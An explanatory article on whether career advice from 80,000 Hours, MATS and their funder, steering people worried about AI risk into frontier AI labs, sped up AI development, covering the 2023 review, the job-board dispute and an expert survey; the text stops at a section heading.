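# Career advice that sends people worried about AI risk to frontier AI labs, and whether it sped up AI development

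## Who gives the advice, who follows it, and what is in dispute

Many people in and around AI research think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They fear that developers could lose control of a system far more capable than themselves, or that someone could use such a system to make weapons of mass destruction. For about a decade, career advisers, training programmes and friends have encouraged people with this worry to take jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These recruits were meant to make the companies more careful, or to learn skills there that they could later use for safety work. Critics say the recruits have also helped the labs build dangerous systems sooner.

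Many people worried about AI risk belong to the effective altruism movement, the rationalist community, or both. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others. The rationalist community formed around online writing about how to reason well, much of it on the forum LessWrong, and its members were discussing the dangers of advanced AI long before newspapers covered the subject. Many others who share the worry belong to neither group.

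Much of the career advice in these circles comes from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit founded by two Oxford students in 2011. It publishes guides and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one to one. It has ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016 and has since shifted most of its effort to AI (80,000 Hours, 2025). The largest training programme is MATS, a nonprofit that runs a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London, with mentors from the big labs and independent research groups. MATS says it has helped more than 500 researchers (call on the DMANET mailing list, 2026).

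The main funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mostly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015. The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives a best guess of about $400 million for its spending on the field in 2025, several times that of any other funder. It has supplied over £20 million of the roughly £45 million that 80,000 Hours had received by January 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. Ryan Kidd, writing on behalf of MATS, describes that fellowship as "well-funded" by it too. Coefficient Giving therefore pays for a large part of both the advice and the training. 80,000 Hours also discloses, in a note to its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), that Coefficient Giving co-founder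 Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but they do connect the advisers and trainers to one of the labs.

The labs have their own reasons to employ safety researchers. Leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser degree, Google DeepMind have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and disagreement about safety was part of why seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to found Anthropic. The research is also easier to do inside a lab, where staff have stronger models, more computing power and better experimental tools than outsiders. The labs also have a commercial reason, since a model that does what people want is a more useful product.

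### The terms of the argument

Capabilities work is work that mainly makes AI models more capable, cheaper to train or more widely sold. Safety work is work that mainly aims to reduce the chance that AI causes severe harm.

Safety work can also speed up AI development and help to sell AI products. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers like those they rate highly. Researchers widely regard it as a safety technique because it helps them control models, but 80,000 Hours grants that it has arguably sped up the whole field. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the term "capabilities externalities" for gains in general ability that are a by-product of safety research. A job title is therefore a weak guide to how a job affects the pace of AI, especially since, according to *Safetywashing*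 (2024), people often accept whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* defines career capital as the skills, connections, credentials and money that can help a person have a bigger impact later. A young lawyer who spends three years at a commercial firm and then moves to a legal aid charity brings her training, contacts and savings with her. Whether her work for the firm's clients did any harm is a separate question, which people argue about when the firm is a frontier lab.

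The counterfactual is what would have happened without the advice, the fellowship or the hire. For example, if a man collapses in the street and four people are already calling an ambulance, a fifth call makes no difference because the ambulance would have come anyway.

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done a person's work if that person had not taken the job. In *Replaceability* (2012), Jeff Kaufman describes a surgeon who performs two life-saving operations a week, 45 weeks a year, from age 25 to 70, saving about 4,000 lives. If she instead retires at 47, the other doctors work somewhat longer hours until the hospital hires a replacement, and other surgeons save the 2,000 or so patients she would have saved.

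Career advisers often used this reasoning in the early 2010s but later grew wary of it. The surgeon's case implies only that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks. 80,000 Hours' *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015) explains why it is hard to find out how much smaller. An employer may fail to find anyone else at the same salary. The best applicant may do the job much better than the runner-up would have. The runner-up also takes a job somewhere else, which has effects of its own.

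### From advice to earlier AI

If the advice sped up AI, it did so through a series of steps. The advice persuades someone, such as a student, to work on AI risk. A fellowship, a mentored programme lasting some months, prepares her for the field. A frontier lab hires her into a role where she adds research output that would not otherwise exist, and that output brings powerful AI closer. Acceleration is how much earlier AI progress arrives as a result, measured in days or as a percentage of speed. The flow of people into labs speeds up AI only if every step happens.

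Advice has an effect only if it changes what someone does. Over 3,000 people have told 80,000 Hours that they significantly changed their career plans because of it. That figure is self-reported and covers every cause the organisation has worked on, including pandemics and factory farming. A student who already wanted to work at OpenAI might have gone there without the advice.

The MATS fellowship makes a difference only if it gives a fellow something she would not have found elsewhere. Applicants take reasoning tests and often have interviews, and those on the empirical track also take coding tests, so labs would presumably have hired some of the fellows before long anyway. But MATS also deliberately looks for people whom the usual routes overlook, including technical researchers with no machine learning experience, and for them the fellowship may be decisive.

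She then has to join a frontier lab, and many people with her training do not. Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities, want the same skills, as do universities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. The headline figure from MATS, that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security, does not separate these employers from the labs. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend.)

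How much someone who joins a lab speeds up AI depends largely on their role. 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed it up, including those in sales, fundraising and human resources, because they make the company more successful. Researchers who help train larger models contribute directly, while those who test models for danger contribute little to speed and might even slow the company down. People may not end up in the role they applied for, since 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing jobs try out for something else.

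A new researcher adds little to a lab if it turned away a runner-up who would have done equally well. 80,000 Hours doubts that this is the usual case, because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that the labs are short of able people. If the runner-up then joins a rival lab, the industry still has one more researcher than it would have had without her. So her effect on the pace of AI in general depends less on whether one lab could have filled her job than on whether she would otherwise have stayed out of AI development altogether.

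For the advice to have sped up AI development, a recruit's extra work must also have advanced the whole field, not just her employer's position in it. A discovery at one lab can spread through publication or leaks, and rivals who see it may speed up their own work. But the labs also compete for the same computing power, staff and investment, so one lab's gain is partly another's loss.

Each link in the chain from advice to faster AI development passes on only part of what reaches it, so small disagreements compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people follow the advice and a fifth of them would otherwise have stayed out of AI, which leaves 200. If a quarter of those get jobs at frontier labs, 50 remain, and if half of the 50 do work that mainly speeds up the models, 25 remain. If each of the 25 adds half of what they appear to add, the labs have gained the equivalent of 12.5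 capabilities researchers. Someone who thinks each of the four fractions is half as large will get an estimate sixteen times smaller, or less than one researcher. The two sides could also disagree about how much each researcher speeds up a lab. Alumni counts give some evidence on who gets which job. Nobody seems to have directly measured the last two links, which are how many of those hired mainly speed up the models and how much they really add, so people argue from estimates and opinion surveys.

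Both the benefits and the harms attributed to the advice and the fellowships depend on whether they change people's careers. Someone who credits them with hundreds of safety researchers who would not otherwise exist cannot also say that the people who ended up in capabilities work would have gone there anyway, unless there is a reason why the two groups differ. One possible reason is that safety roles can be very hard to fill, because they require rare skills and an understanding of the risks, while a great many people apply to the labs for ordinary research jobs. The dispute depends partly on how far this is true.

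### The two opposed claims

On one view, the advice puts careful people where they are needed. A few companies decide how to train and test the most capable models and when to release them, and they will keep doing so whether or not worried people join. If worried people stay away, others who think less about the danger will take the jobs. Staff can do safety research on the newest systems and write the rules for releasing them. Good practice can also spread between companies. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which committed it to stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew up comparable documents within a year or so, apparently influenced by Anthropic's policy.

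Employees also gain knowledge and standing that they can use against their employer's wishes or after they leave. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab staff that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". One of its examples is Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute.

Critics argue that people worried about AI risk who join frontier labs supply scarce talent to companies racing to build what they fear. Competition gives the labs a strong incentive to move as fast as they can, and they need able researchers to do it. People who have thought hard about advanced AI for years, and who care a great deal about it, are unusually valuable recruits. In the critics' view, each one who joins leaves the world a little less time to work out how to make powerful systems safe. Working at a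 lab may also change the employee, whose colleagues, salary and shares all give her reasons to worry less. Critics call it value drift when surroundings and incentives, rather than good arguments, change someone's mind.

Coefficient Giving argues that companies left to themselves spend too little on safety, because the rewards for advancing AI are immediate and go to the company, whereas the risks are uncertain, distant and fall on other people. A supporter of sending people worried about AI risk to frontier labs concludes that donors should train safety staff because the market will not. A critic can start from the same argument and conclude that a company under competitive pressure will direct whatever staff it gets towards the product.

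Even if everyone agreed that the advice sent people to frontier labs and that those people sped up AI development, they could still disagree about whether this did harm, because some people deny that earlier AI is worse. Their main argument is that computing power keeps growing whatever researchers do. If researchers hold back now and catch up later, they may have far larger machines, and AI could then advance too suddenly for anyone to adapt. A second argument is that a responsible company in the lead may keep less cautious ones from setting the pace, though this works only if such a company exists.

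The advisers concede much of the critics' case. 80,000 Hours calls the simple argument against speeding up AI "very powerful" and recommends against most jobs at the labs for anyone who does not have great trust in the company's leadership. Some critics go further and say that no one should do work that advances AI until there is a plan to make it safe. Others accept safety jobs at a lab but object to people taking capabilities jobs for the career capital. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked eleven experts about such jobs and got conflicting answers. One expert thought the considerations on either side were of comparable size.

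## What the advisers recommended, and how it changed

80,000 Hours was helping its readers get jobs at AI labs by 2018. That November, its director of research, Robert Wiblin, interviewed two engineers on its podcast. Daniel Ziegler had dropped out of a machine learning PhD at Stanford, prepared for six weeks and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Catherine Olsson had left a PhD in computational neuroscience for OpenAI and then moved to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Wiblin and Harris (2018) pointed out in *PhD or programming?* that the PhD might have taken Ziegler six years. They hoped that others could copy him, which would bring new people into machine learning jobs quickly.

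Olsson wrote the instructions in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) for software engineers good enough to pass a Google interview. She told those without machine learning experience to expect at least 200 hours of practice. Her case study was Ziegler, who had asked Dario Amodei, then the leader of OpenAI's safety team and now the head of Anthropic, what to learn. On Amodei's advice, Ziegler studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. He and a housemate read 20 to 30 papers and rebuilt a handful of the algorithms, spending two to ten days on each. Olsson told beginners that they did not need to focus on safety at this stage, so the training would have prepared them equally well for capabilities work.

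Nearly all the vacancies she listed were for safety or closely related research, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and some smaller organisations. She suggested that readers who could not get such a job might take another one for the experience and move to safety later. In an online comment she was more encouraging, saying that anyone who could get a job anywhere in Google Brain or DeepMind could probably find the right mentors there and start doing relevant work. 80,000 Hours added a note in February 2022 that the need for engineers seemed even greater, and that they needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied. The page now ends with a warning that working at a leading AI lab might cause harm. 80,000 Hours seems to have added this warning after it reviewed such jobs in 2023.

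People have objected that this advice could backfire for about as long as it has been given. When the podcast was new, 80,000 Hours announced a batch of articles to effective altruists online, including one on machine learning careers. A reader complained that the article ignored the risk that sending more people into the field could bring strong AI sooner, even if 80,000 Hours' followers were more careful than the average recruit. Someone replied that an extra AI researcher makes a tiny difference, while an extra safety researcher makes a large one because so few people work on safety. That reply compares safety research with all of machine learning, which is far bigger than the few teams that train the most capable models.

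### The 2023 review

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published staff member Benjamin Hilton's review of jobs at "leading AI labs". It also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, with "non-safety roles" in its title. Hilton's verdict was "it's complicated", and that has remained the official verdict, though the advice accompanying it has changed a good deal.

Hilton wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety" and that a careful lab in the lead could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, but he warned that a careless or unlucky one could cause it. He declined to say which lab was best. A reader asked whether the choice of lab wasn't rather important for an engineer considering capabilities work. 80,000 Hours replied that it had no confident view, though it would be useful to reach one.

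Hilton judged that advancing AI capabilities was, broadly, "probably harmful", but he thought that many jobs which advance them, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do good. He argued that beginners have little effect on the world either way, so the main result of a first lab job is what they learn and whom they meet. He guessed that it was good for 80,000 Hours to "sometimes recommend" jobs that could harmfully advance capabilities, and added that the organisation could easily change its mind. The argument about beginners covers only the first year or two, because an engineer who stays and does well is no longer a beginner, and the effect of her work can no longer be discounted.

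Hilton ruled out some jobs for anyone who did not "feel awesome" about the lab as a force for good. These included marketing, commercialisation, fundraising and making the training of very large models more efficient. He also told people to keep 6 to 12 months of living costs in savings so that they could afford to leave.

A May 2024 copy of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, from less than a year after the original, differs mainly in saying "company" instead of "lab". It still describes the top companies "as of 2023" as reasonably inclined towards safety, although by then OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, for alleged dishonesty, and he had returned and replaced the board.

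### How many people the advice reached

80,000 Hours gives advice through one-to-one calls, a job board and published material, which reaches by far the most people. 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that the time people spent with its published material grew by 30% between 2022 and 2024. A reader calculating the cost per hour used totals of 446,000 hours for 2022 and 579,000 for 2024. By September, the 2025 total was already more than double the 2024 total, mostly because of videos. These figures cover every subject the organisation writes about, and a video about AI may have nothing to do with jobs.

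The calls reach fewer people but go into much more depth. In a public Q&A in September 2023, Abigail Hoskin and her fellow advisers said each full-time adviser takes about 400 calls a year, which is fewer than two per working day, because each call also involves preparation, introductions and follow-up emails. According to 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, the team has advised thousands of people, and 76% of them said they had changed their plans to something with more impact. The first success story on that page is about Ethan Perez, who went on to lead safety research at Anthropic.

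One questioner had heard the joke that the calls "just tell everyone to go into AI safety", and asked what share of callers the advisers pointed towards the top labs, policy work and other options. Hoskin's team couldn't say. They did not think anyone tracked the share sent towards AI safety, and said they often discuss several causes in one call and leave the choice to the caller. In their answers, they recommended entering technical safety work through academia or ordinary software engineering ahead of fellowships for effective altruists, and advised people whom employers kept rejecting to build skills in industry first. They didn't say whether "industry" included frontier labs.

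An early redesign of the 80,000 Hours job board increased its listings from about 20 vacancies to more than 100, and by September 2023 it had 392 for mid-career and senior people alone. The organisation reported that clicks on vacancies tripled between 2020 and 2022, as did the number of one-to-one calls.

The number of people who then changed jobs is much harder to estimate. By the end of 2022, 80,000 Hours had tracked 604 changes of career plan and guessed that the true number was closer to 2,000, since it expects to hear about only a fraction of them. It also knew of about 27 cases involving its headhunting service, and thought its list of people who had found work through the job board was incomplete. Asked for more detail on cost-effectiveness, 80,000 Hours replied that much of the data contains personal details or comes from other people's analyses that it cannot share.

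None of these figures separates frontier labs from other employers, and the count of plan changes stops in 2022, before the labs grew fastest. Any specific estimate of how many people 80,000 Hours sent to frontier labs is therefore a guess.

### The quarrel over the job board

People who go straight to the job board may not see the review's warnings. In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, emailed 80,000 Hours about jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that the board listed under AI safety. Several had little to do with safety. OpenAI wanted someone to look after its staff's computers and office network, and Anthropic wanted a product manager to build prototypes and a "prompt engineer and librarian" to work out good practice for its customers. In the board's heading, 80,000 Hours described the jobs as "handpicked" to help readers tackle the world's most pressing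 problems.

Ellen also argued that OpenAI's pursuit of ever larger models had pushed Google and others to copy it, that Anthropic was on a similar path, and that safety advisers should not send staff to either company. If 80,000 Hours would not remove the jobs, he wanted a warning on each one, because he thought more than half of the job board's visitors knew little about the labs' record. 80,000 Hours took down one listing, for a software engineer on OpenAI's human data team, because the role now looked closer to capabilities work than it had when first posted. Little else changed, and Ellen published his email in February 2024.

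Hilton replied publicly that 80,000 Hours did not accept that safety research at the labs did net harm. He wrote that working in a lab, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best career step for some readers, and that this was "the core reason" for listing such jobs. He added that the board listed only jobs consistent with his review. Ellen asked how many of the people who clicked through had read the review, and later wrote that staff had not responded to his points.

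Three months later, several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than humans. 80,000 Hours says they cited a lack of support, and that OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the computing power it had publicly promised. It also emerged that OpenAI had used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it.

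That summer a writer who goes by Raemon called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board altogether. He didn't mind it publishing long articles about whether to work at a lab, though he disagreed with them. But he argued that a job listing steers people into a manipulative company without telling them what they need to know. He thought a few people might still do good at OpenAI, but only with an explicit plan for coping with its culture, and he doubted that such people find work through job boards. He also favored removing Anthropic's jobs, but thought the case was less clear.

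The head of the job board agreed with much of this. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would put existential safety (preventing AI from wiping out humanity or permanently ruining its future) first, and since the scandals the board had listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs. But he did not regard a listing as an endorsement of the employer. He wrote that the board exists to show people jobs where they can work on the most pressing problems or build the career capital to do so, and that a job can be good even at a company whose mission he rejects. His clearest example was information security, since even a reckless company wants to stop thieves copying its models, and the world is better off if it succeeds.

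Critics replied that 80,000 Hours is known for recommending careers that do good, so listing a job on its board endorses the job, whether or not its staff see it that way. They also asked how 80,000 Hours could tell which of OpenAI's "safety" jobs were really about safety. Raemon thought there was about a 60% chance that one alignment job then on the board was really capabilities work. The head of the board relied on OpenAI's own description of the team and said he would change his mind if its published research did not match. Other commenters said that people who joined OpenAI for safety research had generally not ended up in other work against their will. One had heard of staff under heavy pressure to make their safety research useful for products, which is harder to spot from outside than a change of job title.

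A commenter called Elizabeth raised the objection most relevant to acceleration. She questioned whom the listing helped, since OpenAI is the best-known AI company in the world and anyone able to do important safety work there would already have heard of it. She suspected that it mainly swayed people who were hesitating, by lending the job 80,000 Hours' good name. One defender of the board agreed that the listings probably did little good, but replied that, if so, they also did little harm. If strong applicants, including capabilities researchers, find OpenAI on their own, removing the listings would barely slow the company. The board would then matter only for undecided people and for jobs at lesser-known employers. Nobody has published a count of the undecided people.

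80,000 Hours reworded the disclaimers on its listings over the following weeks. Raemon called the new wording an improvement, but others wanted further changes. One organiser of AI safety groups said she was considering telling people not to trust 80,000 Hours until its job board carried warning labels. Ellen pointed out that the stricter rule applied only to OpenAI, and that the board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic.

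### The current advice

80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to rewrite the review, because the events of the previous year had made it more worried about jobs at frontier labs. It published the new version that August. The overall recommendation changed little. 80,000 Hours still thinks that a job at a frontier lab is the best option for some readers, and that some of these jobs could do extreme harm. But it now also thinks that most jobs at these companies mainly speed up AI development, so it has lengthened its list of jobs to avoid. The 2023 list left out most office jobs, such as those in product, design and operations.

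80,000 Hours favours technical safety research, some governance research and advocacy, writing and applying the company's rules for releasing models safely, and information security, such as protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) from theft. It thinks these jobs can reduce risk even at a company that is making things worse overall. The value of other jobs depends on the company. The staff write that securing powerful systems is probably useful wherever one does it, while working in a lab's communications team "very much isn't".

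The advice now puts less weight on joining a lab to change it from within. In 2023 Hilton listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, security and standards among the main advantages of a job there. The summary no longer includes that advantage and lists high pay and prestige instead. The current advice is that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join, though such influence may come as a bonus.

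80,000 Hours still rates the career capital from frontier lab jobs among the best available for AI safety work, but it now lists drawbacks too. Pay that rises with length of service can make it hard to leave, and governments and independent testers may distrust an applicant who still owns shares in a lab. 80,000 Hours also discusses acceleration more than it used to. It calls a rule against work that mainly speeds up AI "pretty reasonable" but does not treat it as always decisive.

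The advice still makes an exception for people who trust the company's leadership. This exception covers many applicants, because people who apply to a lab are more likely than others to trust it. 80,000 Hours warns of a similar bias among the lab's staff, whom the company has selected for their belief in its decisions, and advises applicants to judge the company by costly actions such as large expenditures.

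Parts of the page are out of date. 80,000 Hours has edited it since 2024, adding a mention of OpenAI's legal fight in 2025 to free its business from the nonprofit's control, but the header still gives August 2024 as the last substantial update. The page still lists Meta among the four leading companies, "as of summer 2024". 80,000 Hours also still advises that work on post-training, the stage after a model's first large training run, probably speeds up AI development less than building bigger models does. Within months of that judgement, labs were getting large gains in reasoning from post-training on automatically checked tasks. Someone who chose a post-training job in 2025 because it seemed the less harmful kind of capabilities work would have been relying on an outdated view of how models improve.

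80,000 Hours' newer material puts more emphasis on non-technical work. Its *Half-year update* (2026) announced a new edition of its career guide, by co-founder Benjamin Todd, with two added chapters on AI. In an interview about the book that May (Qureshi, 2026), Todd said AI risk is no longer a problem for technical researchers alone. He said organisations that 80,000 Hours rates highly keep telling it that they lack managers, accountants, recruiters and people who can write for the public, and that someone with that experience could move into the field in a couple of months. The review discourages taking some of these same jobs at frontier labs. An accountant following both pieces of advice would look for work at a safety nonprofit or research institute, where helping the employer grow doesn't mean speeding up AI.

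Todd also said that some of the forecasters he most respects had told him there could be a 10% chance of AI research beginning to automate itself within the year. He doesn't think everyone should plan for the fastest scenario, because a new graduate has far less influence now than a senior official. But short timelines weaken the case for taking a lab job purely to build skills. If the decisive years come before the end of the decade, a graduate who spends three years on capabilities work has little time left to use what she learned.

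### The funder's ties to Anthropic

The footnote disclosing the funder's family tie to Anthropic has become more detailed since May 2024. The version from that month says only that Holden Karnofsky, who wrote an article the review links to on what AI companies can do to reduce risks, co-founded the funder. The current version adds that he is married to Anthropic's president and that she owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the footnote is still about Karnofsky's interests as the author of that article, and it doesn't appear beside the passages in which 80,000 Hours compares the labs.

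Those passages treat Anthropic better than its rivals, listing specific worries about OpenAI but none about Anthropic. 80,000 Hours also reports that AI Lab Watch, a website that scores companies on avoiding extreme risks, gave Anthropic the highest overall score. There are ordinary explanations for this, since OpenAI's failures in 2023 and 2024 were public and serious, and 80,000 Hours didn't assign the score. Still, a reader considering a job at Anthropic would be better served if the funder's interest were stated next to the comparison.

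### Advisers who point elsewhere

Not all the early advice offered capabilities jobs as a fallback. Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who also coached people for 80,000 Hours, advised software engineers to aim directly for jobs on safety teams. He told them that becoming a research engineer on one was often realistic, and that the bar was high, "but not insanely so".

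Ellen goes much further and thinks nobody in AI safety should promote frontier labs as places to work. He doesn't expect a safety team to keep up with a company that is enlarging its models as fast as it can, and he suspects that many of the team's members have a nearly ceremonial role that the company can use to look responsible. Another forum user defended these jobs, arguing that employees can watch what a lab does and report it. Ellen agreed that this was the crux, and said that having safety researchers inside might be good on balance if staff really do expose dangerous practices. He advised people already at the labs to see a lawyer experienced in protecting whistleblowers before collecting any evidence.

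One participant in the OpenAI argument wanted the whole community to treat work on advanced AI as shameful. This commenter thought that a decade of trying to influence the labs from inside had failed, but that moral disapproval might still reduce their funding and supply of talent. 80,000 Hours can't take this position while it recommends safety jobs at the same companies, and the commenter thought that recommending even a few such jobs would undermine the disapproval. The two sides therefore disagree about more than the value of a particular job, because if public disapproval could slow the labs, every respected person who joined one would make it less convincing, whatever she worked on.

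## Taking a capabilities job to build skills

Suppose an engineer who worries about AI risk can't yet get a safety job, but a frontier lab offers her a job making its models more capable. The argument for accepting is that she will do little harm while she learns and a lot of good afterwards.

1. As a junior employee, she adds little to what the lab's models can do. Her work has to be small next to everyone else's, and bringing powerful AI slightly closer has to do only slight harm.
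2. She learns a great deal. The lab has to teach her things useful for safety that she couldn't learn as well in a less harmful job.
3. She later moves into safety work. She has to still want to, someone has to hire her, and there has to be time left.
4. She then does more good than she earlier did harm. Only the extra good counts, meaning what she achieves beyond what she would have achieved after training somewhere else.

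80,000 Hours sees some merit in the argument for taking a capabilities job to build skills, which builds on Hilton's point that beginners have little effect either way. But it is wary because people could justify unethical conduct in the same way, and it generally advises trying hard to find somewhere else to learn.

### What eleven experts said

For its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven answered, and it published their answers in full and anonymously. It had picked people who disagreed with one another, so the number on each side doesn't show how common each view is. Readers also can't tell which of the eleven worked at a lab.

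Four of them were open to people taking capabilities jobs for the experience. Expert 1 thought that someone early in her career should probably take a technical job at a lab if she could get one and expected to like it and be better at it than at her other options. Even on fairly pessimistic views of capabilities work, Expert 1 expected the good from the skills she gained to outweigh the harm from her work as a junior employee. Expert 1 might have answered differently if convinced that a month of capabilities progress did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good.

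Expert 10 thought effective altruists worry too much about speeding up AI, because one engineer usually makes little difference. Expert 8 considered the line between capabilities and safety too blurred to guide most careers. Several years earlier, few people concerned with extreme risks had paid much attention to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but many now thought it a valuable bet. Expert 8 expected the same change of opinion about other subjects that look like capabilities work. Expert 4 was less sure, and supported capabilities jobs only for people who keep friends who worry about AI risk and keep reading about it, to guard against value drift.

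Experts 2 and 11 also defended some capabilities work, but not as a way to build skills. Expert 2 had in mind safety research that also makes models more capable, such as amplification, in which people use AI assistants to help them supervise stronger AI. Expert 11 thought the danger depends mainly on whether the first few labs to build transformative AI can deal with one another in good faith. On this view, a capabilities job is worthwhile for someone who can honestly make one major lab think it 1% less likely that another will betray it, but perhaps not for someone who can manage only 0.1%. Expert 11 told people who can't judge whether they are having this effect to stay out of capabilities research altogether, which would probably exclude many beginners.

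Experts 6 and 7 were more cautious. Expert 7 accepted capabilities research that brings a big benefit of some other kind, but advised scepticism by default. Expert 6's advice depended on what the work would speed up. Expert 6 was most worried by work that removes an obstacle to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), for example by making it cheaper to train large models. Expert 6 told people to avoid such work "even if there is a learning or career upside", unless it clearly helped alignment or the lab took careful steps to limit the harm.

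Experts 1 and 6 would probably agree about students. Expert 6 told them not to worry, because the vast majority of student projects don't end up mattering much. The two experts would disagree about a new graduate offered a job on a lab team that makes large training runs more efficient. Expert 1, who judges mainly by seniority, would probably tell her to accept, while Expert 6, who judges by the work itself, would tell her to refuse. Expert 6's rule has become harder to apply since 2023, when Expert 6 thought a trained model could be made more useful without improving its understanding of the world, which seemed to be the main source of danger. Labs have since made large gains in reasoning through post-training.

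The remaining three were against. Expert 3 thought the harm of bringing AGI closer far outweighs any indirect benefit, because some safety work needs time that can't be recovered later. They imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one. If the world survives for only five years after AGI arrives, researchers could solve half the problem in that time, so they would need to have spent 10 years on the other half beforehand. More skilled researchers can't fully make up for lost years if each step depends on the one before.

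Expert 5 said that nobody has a plan for surviving AGI, and objected above all to publishing advances, releasing models and making AI look exciting or profitable. But even Expert 5 considered AI jobs acceptable at companies that keep their research private and don't push the frontier. Expert 9 said that a few top researchers account for a great deal of progress, so a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities both leaves more time for safety work and contributes to it. Expert 9 also advised judging the team as well as the company, because some companies known for their concern about safety have large teams working to speed up AI.

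### One person among 6,000

Expert 8 was the only expert who tried to calculate how much a new recruit adds. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in 2021, so one more person would increase that number by less than 0.02%. Expert 8 thought the benefits to safety were likely to be much larger, partly because they did not think that getting AI slightly sooner would reduce safety much.

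The number of NeurIPS authors is the wrong denominator for a job at a frontier lab, because many of them work on statistical theory, medical images or other subjects that have little to do with the largest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways. If there were 600 of them, one more would add 1/600, which is ten times Expert 8's figure. If there were 2,000, one more would add three times Expert 8's figure. The labs have grown since then, so one person's share would be smaller now. Progress would also not speed up in proportion to staff, because computing power limits it too, though Anthropic's head of training, Nick Joseph, said in 2024 that people and time were the scarcer resources.

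The calculation also treats every researcher as average. If a few people produce most of the advances, the average effect of a hire is much larger than the typical effect. A critic of the survey's more optimistic answers thought this might be especially true of people who follow 80,000 Hours' advice. This is a problem for the skill-building argument, which depends on people talented enough to matter a great deal to safety in a few years, because such people will probably soon become important to a capabilities team too.

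Expert 8 calculated the fraction that one more person adds to the thousands of AI researchers, but the argument also needs the same fraction for safety researchers. Far fewer people work on safety, so one more person would be a larger share of that field, which helps Expert 8's case. The result still depends on how much a given share of each field is worth, and the experts disagreed about that.

Expert 8 said that the argument doesn't apply to "big actors, like significant labs or funders". A career adviser with a large audience is arguably a big actor too, so the argument may be unsound as general advice even if it is sound for one reader. By Expert 8's count, one engineer adds 1/6,000, so if an adviser persuaded 300 engineers with this argument, they would add 5%.

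### Learning the same skills elsewhere

Many of the critics accept that people need practice with AI before they can do good safety work, but they don't think a frontier lab is the place to get it. Joe Rogero, who in 2025 advised software engineers against working at frontier labs in any role, once believed a lab was the best place to learn, until a colleague pointed out how hard it is to get in. He now argues that anyone a lab hires to do machine learning research is probably good enough to do it elsewhere. He also thinks labs are poor places to learn because their teams are chaotic, many people leave and newcomers get little direct mentoring.

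His argument works better for researchers than for engineers. There are few places outside the labs where a good programmer could learn to work on very large training runs, but she may not need that skill for the safety work she has in mind. Rogero suggests organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research for people who already have machine learning skills, and policy groups for those who want to work on rules for AI. 80,000 Hours recommends many of the same places, as well as universities and companies that use AI in products without advancing the frontier. It also says people can learn many of the relevant skills in jobs unrelated to AI, such as software engineering at a large technology firm.

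Mowshowitz accepts that someone might reasonably take a real safety job at a lab, but he thinks people who share his worries should not build frontier models at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital. He says almost any other company working with AI offers plenty of experience while adding far less to the danger. He also doubts the prestige is worth much, because people who can build things will find a way in without it.

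A cybersecurity specialist at a software company went further in 2026 and argued that most AI safety work belongs in the organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals. US banking guidance from 2011, for example, requires banks to have people independent of a model's builders check and challenge it, even if an outside company supplied it. Someone in that job learns how models fail but doesn't make them more capable. They would learn less about AI that resists human control, though, and the specialist conceded that some research, especially interpretability, is best done close to the frontier models.

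These alternatives may not teach everything. In an online discussion of the survey, one opponent of capabilities jobs said that people can safely learn to program with machine learning tools, as long as they aren't building better chips or algorithms. But the opponent thought that the more a capabilities job teaches someone to do original research on unsolved problems, the more likely it is to advance AI. Another commenter defended learning the basics first, since doctoral students take courses before they do research. Someone could follow both views by learning engineering at an ordinary company and research at a university or safety nonprofit.

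### Whether people make the move

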